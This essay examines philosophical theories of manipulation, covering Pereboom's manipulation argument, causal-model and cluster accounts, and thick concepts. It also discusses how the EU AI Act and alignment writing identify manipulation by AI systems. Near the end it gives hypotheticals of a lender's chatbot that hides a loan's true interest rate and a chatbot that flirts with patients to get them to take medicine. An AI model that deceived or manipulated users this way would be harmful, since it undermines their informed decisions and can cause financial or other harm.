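In each case, Plum meets four conditions that compatibilists, who think freedom and determinism can coexist, have offered as sufficient for acting freely. He acts from his own character, his desires fit his desires about his desires, his reasoning responds to reasons, and he can control himself in the light of moral ones. Pereboom's argument then goes as follows:

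1. Plum is not free and morally responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between one case and the next can explain why he would be responsible in the later case but not in the earlier one.
3. Therefore, he is not free and morally responsible in Case 4 either.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation for all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision. This implies that manipulation is no worse for a person's freedom than an ordinary causal history in a deterministic universe, but not that determinism is itself a form of manipulation.

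Michael McKenna rejects the first step. His "hard-line" reply is that Plum is responsible even in Case 1 if he meets every condition for acting freely. Many people find that hard to accept, but McKenna thinks compatibilists can't securely avoid it by naming a condition that the manipulated Plum fails to meet, because their opponents can always rewrite the story so that he meets it.

"Soft-line" replies reject the second step by looking for a relevant difference between the cases. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes Fischer's reply, which finds one between Cases 1 and 2. Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible if neuroscientists designed him at the start of his life, but not if they interfere directly with his reasoning, because a responsible person must own the mechanism that produces his decisions.

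### Is the manipulator the source of the action?

In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias offered a soft-line reply based on causal models. They start from interventionism, roughly the view that one variable causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Tierney and Glick explain and criticise this account in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*.

In another example from Mele, Danny lives in a deterministic universe. He finds a wallet containing $500, thinks about returning it and decides to keep the money. Manny's life follows the same course, but a goddess called Diana assembled the atoms of the zygote he grew from so that he would keep the money thirty years later. Many people think Manny is not responsible for the theft. If they are right, and nothing relevant separates him from Danny, then Danny isn't responsible either.

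For Manny, the graph is Diana's decision → Manny's decision → theft. If we intervene to make Manny decide to return the wallet, the theft doesn't happen, so his decision is one of its causes, as Danny's is. Deery and Nahmias then ask which cause is the *source* of the theft, by which they mean the cause with the strongest link to it. The link from X to Y is stronger than the link from W to Y if:

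1. with the background held fixed, it predicts Y under a wider range of interventions on X than the other link does under interventions on W;
2. it predicts Y across a wider range of relevant changes in the background.

The second condition is the important one for Diana. The table illustrates it with three versions of the evening.

| Background | Manny or Danny has decided to keep the money | Diana has decided that Manny will keep it | The distant past is as it was before Danny's theft |
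|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary evening | theft | theft | theft |
| It rains | theft | theft | perhaps no theft |
| A police officer suddenly appears | no theft | theft | perhaps no theft |

Diana wants the theft to happen and can foresee the officer, so she would have made Manny bolder or changed some other detail. No one adjusts the distant past to make Danny steal, so with a different background he might have acted differently. Deery and Nahmias conclude that Diana is the source of Manny's theft but Danny is the source of his own. On their view, a person can be responsible for an action only if his own decision-making is its source, so Danny can be responsible and Manny is not.

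The result depends on how we describe Diana's contribution. Marius Usher, who also uses interventionism, objects that she acts thirty years in advance and cannot control the weather on the night. Tierney and Glick answer that if it were going to rain, she would have carried out her plan differently. This answer works if the variable is her decision that Manny will steal. If the variable is the exact arrangement of atoms she chose, a change in the weather could break the link between her choice and the theft, and Diana would look much more like Danny's distant past.

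### Bosses, lightning and persistent friends

Tierney and Glick's main objection is that the two conditions can favor different causes. Suppose a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision meets the first condition better, because he can choose among many methods and times, and his choice predicts how the murder happens. The boss can decide little more than whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision meets the second condition better, because the payment gives the assassin a reason to carry on if circumstances change.

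If the second condition matters more, the boss is the source and the assassin isn't responsible, which seems wrong. If the first matters more, the assassin is responsible, but Diana's link may no longer be stronger than Manny's, since her advantage comes from the second condition. We could instead say that one link is stronger than another only if it is stronger on both conditions. Then the boss and the assassin can share responsibility, which seems sensible, but Manny may also share it with Diana.

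Another objection replaces the manipulator with a natural force. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until a freak electromagnetic event changed her. If Sally isn't responsible for killing her neighbour, it is hard to see why Natalie would be responsible for doing the same. Bypassing theories treat them alike because the process bypassed both women's capacities. Deery and Nahmias accept that a person can be responsible for an action when an outside cause doesn't have the strongest link to it. This seems to apply when the outside cause is a force that would not adapt to changed circumstances.

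That looks like a serious problem for a theory of responsibility. But as a theory of manipulation, theirs gives the better answer about Natalie, because lightning and magnetism don't manipulate people. The causal history of her preference can show that something bypassed her reasoning without showing that anyone manipulated her.

Deery and Nahmias later added a different reply in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*. They argue that determinism does not make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws of nature like ours. If they are right, a manipulator in such a world could not simply calculate what a zygote would do thirty years later.

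Their account of sources is less useful for ordinary manipulation. Suppose Irving is determined to keep Tonya off the ferry. If she doubts his warning, he will nag her, and if nagging fails, he will try guilt. His decision would therefore lead her to stay off the ferry under a wide range of circumstances. But an honest friend who knew that the ferry was about to sink would be just as persistent. He might show her the forecast, ring her sister or fetch the captain. A robust link shows how determined an influencer is, but we can't tell from it whether he is honest.

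We can distinguish the two men by including the danger among the background conditions. The friend would let Tonya go on a safe night, but Irving would still stop her. This works because the danger gives her a reason to stay. The result therefore depends heavily on which background changes count as "relevant", and the modeller has to choose them.

### Taking over someone's decision

Buckareff's soft-line reply to Pereboom concerns only Case 1. He argues that when the neuroscientists press the button, Plum doesn't decide to kill White, so there is no decision to assess as free or unfree.

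His model is a kind of deviant causal chain that passes through another person's intentions. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads your intention to move and then produces the nerve impulses that move your body. You move as you intended, but whether you do so is up to him. Many philosophers think that you have not acted intentionally. Buckareff sees the same structure in Case 1:

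- Plum intends to make up his mind about killing White.
- The neuroscientists know this and intend him to decide in favour.
- They alter his neural states, knowing that this will ensure the decision.
- Plum ends up intending to kill her.

According to Buckareff, someone exercises intentional agency only if he guides the process himself from the first intention to its completion. In Case 1, Plum starts the process but the neuroscientists guide it to the end, whereas in Case 4 nobody takes over from him.

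Buckareff grants that a prosthesis in Plum's brain could complete his decisions, as the neuroscientists do, without destroying his agency, provided that the device only helps him make up his mind. The neuroscientists, by contrast, intend to bring about an outcome of their own. Buckareff adds that a device built to carry out their intentions would undermine Plum's agency as surely as they do.

A graph can represent this, since the path from Plum's first intention to his final one runs through somebody else's intention. But Pereboom also imagines a machine that came together by chance, carries out nobody's intentions, and has the same effect on Plum. If the machine still takes control of the process away from him, then something other than the neuroscientists' intentions undermines his agency. Pereboom could also drop Case 1 and start his argument from Case 2, which requires a separate reply.

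Ordinary manipulation is even less like taking over someone's decision in Buckareff's sense. Irving doesn't take over Tonya's decision when he makes her feel guilty, because she weighs the guilt and decides for herself.

### How a manipulator's intentions affect blame

Pereboom's first step appeals to what people find intuitive, so psychologists have tested which features of manipulation affect people's judgments. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw told 78 people about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village for food and kill innocent people. In one version, the government destroys the food to provoke the raid, and in the other it does so by accident. In both versions, the workers know nothing about the government's intentions.

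Participants rated how much they agreed that the workers should be blamed. The average rating was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when the government had planned the raid. Blame for the government rose from 5.05 to 6.27.

A further study with 334 people kept the government's plan the same and changed only which village the workers attacked. Participants blamed the workers less when they attacked the village the government had in mind (3.89) than when they attacked a different one (4.27). They blamed the government almost equally in both versions, so they weren't just moving blame from the workers to the government.

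Phillips and Shaw think intentions change how people see the causes. In one study with four stories, participants agreed more strongly that the first party had caused the second to act when the first party intended it (5.45) than when it was accidental (3.69). These causal judgments statistically accounted for much of the difference in blame. In a study of 300 people, participants thought the situation itself, such as the lack of food, had the same causal influence in both versions. They apparently saw the workers as under the government's control even though the shortage was the same.

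Murray and Lombrozo (2017) separated the manipulator's contribution into parts in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*. They ran seven experiments with 480 participants each, using six stories with the same causal structure. In one story, a tourist drops something from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and a man named Cedric hits his head and dies.

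Participants rated the businessman's responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged these ratings. The average did not differ significantly by whether a human tourist or a pigeon accidentally dropped the object. Nor did it matter whether the tourist dropped the object intentionally, or whether he foresaw that the businessman would jump. Three other features lowered the ratings. The table gives the averages across all six stories when the second person intends the death.

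| Feature added to the first person's action | Rating of the second person without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intends the second person's action | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Also bypasses the second person's reasoning, for example with a drug that makes him want to kill | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Bypassing had by far the largest effect and was the only feature whose effect clearly ran in the direction of causation. For example, when the tourist merely foresaw Cedric's death, the first person's rating fell from 5.74 to 5.13 if the second person intended the death, although the second person could not affect what the first had already done. Shared responsibility for an outcome may explain such effects without appeal to manipulation.

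Murray and Lombrozo explain their results with an idea close to Deery and Nahmias's. People who intend an outcome tend to find another way to bring it about when something blocks them. The more robustly the outcome depends on one person's intentions, the less it depends on anyone else's, and participants' ratings seem to follow this pattern. Murray and Lombrozo also argue that their results count against arguments like Pereboom's. When the second person intended the death, his average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only if the first person had bypassed his reasoning, and determinism alone doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning.

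However, the versions with and without bypassing differed in causal route as well as in the manipulator's intentions. The businessman swallowed a drug in one version and faced a splash of hot coffee in the other. No version had the pigeon drop the drug by accident, so the experiments can't show whether bypassing lowers responsibility just as much when nobody intends it. An earlier study by Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo cite, suggests it doesn't. In that study, a brain tumour with the same effect as a manipulator lowered people's ratings of responsibility significantly less.

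These experiments also measure blame and causation, and neither team asked participants whether anyone had manipulated the workers or the businessman. Some participants might have said that the government coerced the workers by starving them, and still have blamed the workers less.

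## Is manipulation too dependent on context to be formalized?

Most of the theories so far have needed something that the causal facts don't supply, such as a standard for how much guilt is fitting or an account of what friends owe each other. Some philosophers would expect this, because they think manipulation varies so much between situations that no neutral description could cover every case.

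In an example from Cohen, someone tells a partner, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" This could be rational persuasion if it reminds the partner of the consequences of refusing. With small changes in the circumstances, the same words could be manipulation or a coercive threat. The difference depends on how the two people judge each other's intentions, seriousness and vulnerability.

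That kind of dependence on context doesn't rule out a structural causal model. How serious the speaker is and how serious her partner thinks she is are both facts, so a model can have a variable for each. Formalization would fail only if no set of such variables, however large, could determine whether an act is manipulative.

### Thick concepts and the outsider

Calling an act wrong evaluates it but barely describes it. Calling someone courageous also describes her as willing to face risk. Philosophers call concepts like *courageous* thick, because they both describe and evaluate, and concepts like *wrong* thin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists kind, tactful, selfish and cruel as thick.

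It may seem possible to split a thick concept into a neutral description and a separate evaluation. A modeller could then put the description into a causal model and leave the evaluation to others. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that this can't be done. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets out his argument using the word "chaste":

1. If a neutral description settles what "chaste" applies to, an outsider who doesn't grasp why anyone values chastity could learn to apply the word to new cases.
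2. Such an outsider could not do this.
3. Therefore, no neutral description settles what "chaste" applies to.

An outsider can list everything that insiders call chaste, but she won't know how to continue the list. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985, thought an anthropologist would at least have to imagine holding the insiders' values to do that.

Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails. It is the claim that the cases a concept covers share no pattern we can state in purely descriptive terms. Margaret Little points out that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a spinal tap hurts but isn't cruel. On her view, we can't say what the cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty.

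McDowell can accept that acts that differ evaluatively must also differ in some neutral way. If one act is cruel and another isn't, they differ in some way that an outsider could describe. So there could in principle be a complete list of possible cruel acts, described in neutral terms. Shapelessness implies only that nothing at the neutral level unites the items on the list.

For manipulation, the outsider could be a modeller who receives structural models of many acts of influence, each labelled manipulative or not, but doesn't know why anyone objects to manipulation. She learns that Irving manipulates Tonya when he makes her feel 7 points of guilt about a dinner party, but not when he makes her feel 7 points about abandoning her sick mother. She then has to classify a case where Tonya would miss a colleague's farewell speech. If manipulation is shapeless, she can't work out the answer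 from the earlier cases and their equations.

### Must a learnable concept follow a pattern?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that a concept people can learn must follow some pattern. A child hears adults call a few dozen acts cruel, then applies the word to new acts, and other people mostly agree with her. If cruel acts had nothing in common, it would be hard to explain how she learned to do this from the examples.

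McDowell's supporters can answer that cruel acts do have something in common, their cruelty, and that children learn to see it as they come to share other people's concerns. But a child can judge only from what she sees and hears. Some process in her turns that information into a verdict, and a detailed enough model of the process would classify new cases as she does. The model would also reproduce her mistakes, so it might predict how people use the word "cruel" without identifying which acts really are cruel.

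R. M. Hare rejected the second step of McDowell's argument. He thought an outsider could notice similarities between old cases and new ones, and use them to predict what insiders would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that kind acts might share a pattern of benefiting people by treating them as ends in themselves. This covers many cases, but the phrase "ends in themselves" is not value-neutral.

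One can also accept that the outsider fails and still split the concept. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that "just" means roughly that a distribution is good because of certain properties it has as a distribution, where the definition doesn't specify which properties. An outsider could know this definition and still be unable to pick out just distributions, because she would have to judge which properties make them good. A supplemented model has a similar form. For example, nobody can apply the definition "influence that moves a person's guilt away from the fitting amount" without judging how much guilt is fitting.

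Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, agrees that McDowell's argument doesn't refute every attempt to split thick concepts. But she argues that anyone who thinks they can't be split must accept both shapelessness and the claim that the same feature can count in opposite directions in different cases. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it might be cruel. Refusing could be kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth, but sharing might still be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. Roberts defends shapelessness by arguing that if a neutral pattern matched kindness, an outsider could imitate the insiders without engaging with their evaluations, which she finds implausible.

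In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen grants that the outsider would fail but explains the failure differently. He suggests that we can't specify everything "painful" applies to without relying on an understanding of pain, even though "painful" isn't an evaluative term. Philosophers have also had great difficulty defining "horse". If some descriptive concepts can't be fully specified in other terms, then the fact that "cruel" can't be either shows at most that cruelty can't be reduced to something else, not that evaluation is part of the word's meaning.

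Väyrynen's reply defends the possibility that "manipulation" is a descriptive word, but it does little to help modellers. Even if the word expressed no evaluation, manipulation might, like pain, have no definition in other terms. Researchers who include pain in a causal model usually ask people how much something hurts and don't try to define pain. They could similarly ask people how manipulative an act was, but the model would then contain the answer it was supposed to explain.

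### What "no definition" could mean

The claim that nobody can define manipulation in neutral terms could mean at least three things, with different consequences for a causal model.

| Claim | What a model could still do |
|---|---|
| No neutral definition exists, because the cases share no neutral pattern | classify cases that people have already judged |
| A definition exists, but it is too long for anyone to use | apply the definition, if a program could learn and store it |
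| A definition exists, but nobody can find it without making evaluative judgments | apply the definition once people have found it |

Shapelessness is the first claim. Väyrynen stresses that it doesn't follow from the second, that the pattern is too complex to put into words. If the second claim is true, a program trained on enough examples might classify new cases well, although nobody could check its reasons by reading them. A language model's success wouldn't settle which claim is true, because the model learns from text full of people's evaluations and so doesn't classify cases independently of them.

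The third claim is compatible with a short, simple definition. Water is H₂O, but people who understood the word still had to discover this. Finding a definition of manipulation might similarly take moral argument. Suppose philosophers established that the fitting amount of guilt for missing a party is always one fifth of the host's disappointment. They would have needed evaluative judgment to do so, but anyone could then use the formula in a model to calculate how far Irving had moved Tonya's guilt from the ideal.

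The theories examined so far support the third claim more than the first, because none of them showed that judgments about what is fitting or owed follow no pattern. Counterexamples to existing definitions also don't show that a definition is impossible. Cohen doubts that there is a definition, but allows that such counterexamples may not even refute the definitions they target, because we should expect social concepts to be somewhat vague.

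### Is manipulation a thick concept?

If manipulation is a thick concept, part of understanding it is understanding that it is bad. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation: Charting the field* that manipulation could still sometimes be permissible.

The neutral use of "manipulation" in science doesn't settle whether the concept is thick, since the word could express a neutral concept in the laboratory and a thick one between people. In a more relevant example from Allen Wood, a politician silences a heckler through skilful manipulation, where others would have called security. We might admire the politician for this, and the word "manipulation" doesn't seem out of place. A defender of thickness could say that the politician did something slightly bad to avoid something worse, but that is harder to say about an artist who manipulates an audience's feelings.

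Wood objects that moralized definitions stop the word "manipulation" from explaining why an act is wrong. This objection also seems to count against treating "manipulation" as a thick word, but thick words can still be informative. Calling a teacher cruel, for example, tells us what kind of bad teacher he is.

Marcia Baron's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes it, can account for both the politician and the artist. She thinks there is a presumption that manipulation is wrong, but other considerations can outweigh it, and some situations remove it completely. A footballer who misdirects an opponent, for example, doesn't wrong him at all. On this view, the word's negative tone could fit most cases of manipulation but not all. Jongepier and Klenk suggest a similar compromise, on which manipulation isn't strictly a thick concept but is bad most of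 the time.

Whether a causal model can express manipulation depends less on whether badness is part of the word's meaning than on whether applying the word requires a value judgment. Either can be true without the other. A speaker might use "manipulation" without disapproval but define it by a moralized baseline, such as what friends owe each other. Someone else might think manipulation is bad by definition but discover that it always consists in some neutral feature.

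### A cluster of features

In 1995 Felicia Ackerman gave a different reason why definitions of manipulation fail. She argued that the word has "combinatorial vagueness", a term she took from the philosopher William Alston. Many features count towards calling an influence manipulative, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses. But no feature on her list is necessary or sufficient, and we can't say exactly which combinations are enough. Her list also includes being unethical, so anyone using it in a formal test would first have to judge whether the influence is unethical.

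Cohen's theory is a more elaborate version of this idea. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept. Its instances resemble one another as members of a family do, without all sharing any one feature, and an influence is closer to a typical case of manipulation the more of the relevant features it has. Cohen gives ten criteria:

- the kind of intention behind the influence;
- the intensity of that intention;
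- whether the influencer gets into the target's head;
- whether the influence exploits a psychological vulnerability;
- whether it bypasses or subverts rational control;
- how far it lacks transparency;
- its effect on the target;
- whether the influencer acts for his own sake;
- whether he makes the target a pawn in a larger plan;
- how little people would expect such influence in the situation.

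The last criterion helps with the job candidate, since everyone expects candidates to dress well. Several of the others help explain why Cohen separates manipulation from deception. In one of his cases, a passer-by asks Smith whether the street leads to the market. Smith wants to avoid a conversation, so he lies and says he has no idea. Cohen thinks Smith deceives the passer-by but doesn't manipulate him, because Smith takes no interest in how the passer-by thinks and has no plan for him.

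Manipulation can also occur without deception. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) describes a drug company that makes its tranquillizers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers wrongly come to think these pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen says the company has manipulated their judgment but hasn't deceived them, since the colour of a pill doesn't assert anything.

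### Operating a person

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that a metaphor unites the cluster. When we perceive an influence as manipulation, we see it as like operating a machine, which he calls "mechanification". This idea fits a story that Noggle repeats about B. F. Skinner, a psychologist who studied conditioning. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway.

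Cohen thinks argument and other kinds of influence are usually mixed together, so we can't recognise manipulation by looking for influence without argument. As the details of an influence gradually change, it crosses a threshold and we begin to see it as manipulation. He thinks the details can combine in too many ways for a rule to cover, so we have to rely on perception to tell which combinations are manipulative.

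The metaphor is difficult to express in a causal model because causal models represent everyone as a mechanism. In the ferry model, Tonya's belief follows the rule B = M whether Irving warns her honestly or lies, so the rule doesn't explain why comparing his action to pulling a lever is more apt when he lies. We could add a variable for whether Irving thinks of Tonya as something to operate, but an unreflective nagger may not think of his target in any particular way. We could also ask observers whether the comparison seems apt, but the model would then record their perceptions without explaining them.

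### Scoring a cluster

A cluster concept still lends itself to a formal test. We could give each criterion a score s and a weight w, and count an influence as manipulative if the total reaches a threshold t:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀ ≥ t.

The following two cases of manipulation share no criterion. In the first, a small child nags a parent for a toy. She is determined to have it, wants it for herself and wears the parent down, but she hides nothing and doesn't know how nagging works. The parent calmly decides that the toy is worth the peace and quiet. In the second, the caring surgeon gives the survival rate because it makes patients more likely to agree. She knows how the wording affects them and doesn't tell them, but she has only a mild preference, acts for their sake and causes nothing they would object to.

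The table adds two cases that most people wouldn't call manipulation. One is the candidate who dresses well for an interview. The other is a customer who asks a shop every day for a refund it owes him, until the manager pays him to get peace. A score of 1 means the criterion clearly counts towards manipulation. The scores are illustrative, and other people might fill in some rows differently.

| Criterion | Nagging child | Caring surgeon | Job candidate | Refund customer |
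|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to work on the target like a mechanism | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong intention | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gets into the target's head | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploits a psychological vulnerability | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypasses or subverts rational control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lacks transparency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has an unwanted effect on the target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Acts for the influencer's own sake | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
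| Makes the target a pawn in a larger plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence that people wouldn't expect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, with equal weights | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, all four cases count as manipulation at a threshold of 3, but the child's case doesn't at a threshold of 4. If we double the weight of an unwanted effect, the child's total rises to 4 and the candidate's stays at 3, so a threshold of 4 now separates them. The child's and surgeon's cases can both count as manipulation without sharing a criterion, because either set of features can be enough to reach the threshold.

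But the customer and the child have the same score in every row, so no formula that uses only these scores could separate them, however complicated or weighted. The difference seems to be that the shop owes the customer his money, whereas the parent doesn't owe the child a toy. We could add this as an eleventh criterion, but then we would need a standard for what people owe each other.

Cohen could reply that scores of 0 and 1 are too crude, since many of his criteria come in degrees. He could also say that both cases lie near a vague border, where we shouldn't expect clear verdicts. A model can easily represent degrees and vague borders, but supplying the scores is harder, because someone has to decide what counts as a vulnerability or as subverting a person's reason. The cluster theory therefore still requires evaluative judgment, even though it doesn't need a single definition.

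### A comparison with discrimination

In these examples, a judgment entered the model through the scores or the functions, but it can also enter earlier, when the modeller chooses and names the variables. Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu raise a problem of this kind for causal models of discrimination. They argue that these models presuppose the social meaning they are supposed to measure.

Suppose an employer rejects applicants who have spent two years out of work raising children, and most of these applicants are women. A modeller might draw sex → career gap → rejection, and then hold the gap fixed to see whether sex makes a difference by itself. This treats the gap as a separate effect of sex. But if people in that society expect women to give up work for their children, such gaps may be part of what it is to live as a woman there. Holding the gap fixed would then remove some of what the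 modeller wanted to study. Before deciding whether to hold it fixed, the modeller needs a view about what being a woman means in that society and which differences in treatment are unfair.

Modellers can answer that they only need to intervene on what employers see, not on a person's sex. They can send employers applications that differ only in whether the name is a woman's or a man's, and compare the replies. The effect of this intervention is well defined even if people disagree about what sex is. Modellers can also calculate the result with and without the career gap held fixed, and show how the conclusion depends on that choice.

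This answer justifies the measurement, but someone still has to decide which applications to compare and whether the difference in replies is unfair. Models of manipulation raise the same issue. A variable for "Irving sulks" already depends on context, because silence counts as sulking only when people would expect him to talk, which they wouldn't in a library. A modeller can instead use more neutral variables, one for whether he is silent and another for whether Tonya expects him to speak. This works well for expectations, which are facts about her mind, but less easily for "guilt trip" if that phrase already implies that the guilt is undeserved.

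### Does the idea of manipulation rest on a mistake about free will?

Byrnes wants an AI system to give people advice without manipulating what they want, and he has looked for a precise definition that would separate the two. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he writes that he now suspects no useful definition exists, because the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a false picture of the mind.

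In that picture, each person contains a self whose wants have no causes. When Ahmed acts freely, the chain of causes behind his action ends with this self. When Bob manipulates him, for example by deceiving him about what a button does, the chain runs back through Ahmed to Bob's free will, and Ahmed seems to be Bob's instrument. But people's wants always have causes, such as hormones, upbringing and what others have told them. To express this picture, a causal graph would need a variable for Ahmed's will with no arrows into it, and Byrnes thinks that nothing in the world corresponds to such a variable.

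He adds that people tend to call an interaction counsel if it seems good and manipulation if it seems bad. An AI that understood people well enough to predict their deepest desires would have less and less use for the distinction, since it would see causes behind all of those desires.

Byrnes has also looked for a replacement that doesn't rely on uncaused choices. Penalising an AI for any change in what people want would penalise it for telling them the truth. He finds it attractive to make the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting, but thinks this would make it a poor teacher, because explaining something difficult requires caring whether the listener understands, and new beliefs often bring new desires. He gives more weight to a test of whether the AI pushes people towards or away from what they would conclude with unlimited time to reflect, but he doesn't know how to train an AI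 to have that aim.

His diagnosis fits cases where one person seems to act through another, but an action isn't manipulated just because it traces back to someone else. If Irving truthfully warns Tonya about the ferry, her decision to stay at home also traces back to his decision to warn her, but most people would still say that she made up her own mind. Something else must separate the warning from a lie. On several theories, the difference is something that doesn't require uncaused choices, such as whether her belief is true.

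A concept can also remain usable after we reject the mistaken picture behind it. Byrnes notes that many ideas from everyday physics correspond roughly to precise ones, even though everyday physics is wrong in places. Similarly, Deery and Nahmias's account of the source of an action doesn't require a self outside the causal order. Byrnes's argument shows that one popular way of thinking about manipulation can't be made precise, but it leaves open whether another can.

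### Doing without a definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation distinguishes Ackerman and Cohen, who argue that a traditional definition is impossible, from philosophers who think we can often manage without one. Sophie Gibert argues that we don't need to define manipulation to answer important moral questions about it. Anne Barnhill recommends finding the feature that led people to call an influence manipulative, then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition could capture the ordinary concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against some kinds of manipulation.

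This approach suits causal models because it replaces the question of whether Irving manipulates Tonya with more specific ones. We can ask whether he gave her a false belief, whether she would have sailed without it, and whether his influence would have worked if she had known about it. A structural causal model can represent all three questions. Asking whether he made her feel guiltier than she should requires a supplemented model, but people who disagree about the answer can still agree on whether he gave her a false belief.

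It also avoids assuming that a single moral reason counts against all manipulative acts, which a cluster theory makes doubtful. Jongepier and Klenk observe that if these acts have no element in common, no such reason can depend on a common element. Sulking to get one's way may be bad for one reason and a misleading advertisement for another, while comforting a friend may be fine even if it counts as manipulation.

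A list of known wrongs, however, gives little guidance about unfamiliar tactics. Suppose Irving finds a new way to keep Tonya at home that involves no false belief, undeserved guilt or threat, and she later feels that he used her. Someone with a general theory of manipulation could apply it to the new tactic, but without one they would have to work out from the beginning whether he had wronged her. Gibert could reply that whether he wronged her is the question that matters anyway.

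## How do laws and AI evaluations identify manipulation without an agreed theory?

A philosopher can ask whether Irving wronged Tonya without first defining manipulation. It is harder for lawmakers to ban manipulation without a definition, because companies need to know in advance what the law forbids. AI developers who test their models for manipulation also need a definition so that they can count instances of it. Both groups have adopted working definitions, most of which combine parts of several theories.

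### The European ban

*Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI altogether. Its first ban, Article 5(1)(a), concerns AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Using such a technique isn't enough to break the law. As the German regulator explains in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, several conditions must hold together. In outline, they are:

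1. An AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition was already in the provisional agreement, which Algolia's *Article 5* reproduces, and the final Act keeps it.

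The ban originally fit the bypassing theory, because the European Commission's proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the bans, which Pingen (2025) describes as non-binding in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that one of their examples is an image that flashes up during a video too briefly for viewers to notice. But the guidelines also list misdirection as a subliminal technique, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). A magician's audience can see both of his hands but watches the wrong one, so this use of "subliminal" seems closer to hidden influence than to influence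 that bypasses deliberation.

The phrase "purposefully manipulative" doesn't specify what makes a technique manipulative. Zhong et al. (2024), in *Regulating AI*, try to fill this gap with definitions from psychology and behavioural economics, and identify three subliminal techniques and five manipulative ones. A list like this helps regulators spot known tactics, but it is also open to Noggle's old objection that the same technique can move one person away from an ideal and another towards it.

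The word "purposefully" suggests that the ban requires intent, but the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The words "or the effect" support that reading. "Purposefully" would fit it too if the word describes a technique's function, as in Klenk's account, rather than anyone's intention.

### What a court would have to prove

Let T be the technique, I the person's ability to make an informed decision, Y her decision and H the harm. The ban describes a chain, T → I → Y → H, in which each step must cause the next. A technique that changed her decision without impairing her ability to decide therefore doesn't meet the ban's conditions.

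Suppose a lender's chatbot hides a loan's true interest rate and also mentions, truthfully, that the money will arrive tomorrow. A customer borrows and gets into serious debt. To apply the ban, we compare two decisions:

- Y(1, I(1)), her decision after the conversation that really took place;
- Y(1, I(0)), her decision after the same conversation if she had understood the loan as well as she would have without the trick.

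If she would have borrowed in both cases because she needed the money tomorrow, the hidden rate didn't cause her decision. This is a path-specific effect through I, so it needs a structural causal model and not just a graph.

Experiments can supply only part of the proof. Suppose 30% of users borrow after talking to the deceptive chatbot, compared with 20% of a randomly chosen group who talk to an honest one. At least a third of the borrowers in the first group would not have borrowed from the honest chatbot. The experiment can't show which ones, but an individual who sues needs to prove something about her own decision. The ban also covers distorting a group's behaviour, and an average effect is much better evidence for that.

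The causal model still needs outside standards, including for what counts as an informed decision, an appreciable impairment or significant harm. The harm condition also makes the ban narrower than any theory of manipulation. A chatbot that flirted with patients until they took their medicine might manipulate them, but it would probably not break this law.

Read literally, the ban also doesn't cover failed attempts. If a company has the objective of distorting people's behaviour but nobody decides differently as a result, the third condition isn't met.

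### Sunstein's legal right

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks an approximate definition is good enough for the law, argued in a 2025 book for a legal right not to be manipulated. He defines manipulation roughly as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition combines a trickery theory with a bypassing theory, and applying it requires judging what respect for that capacity involves.

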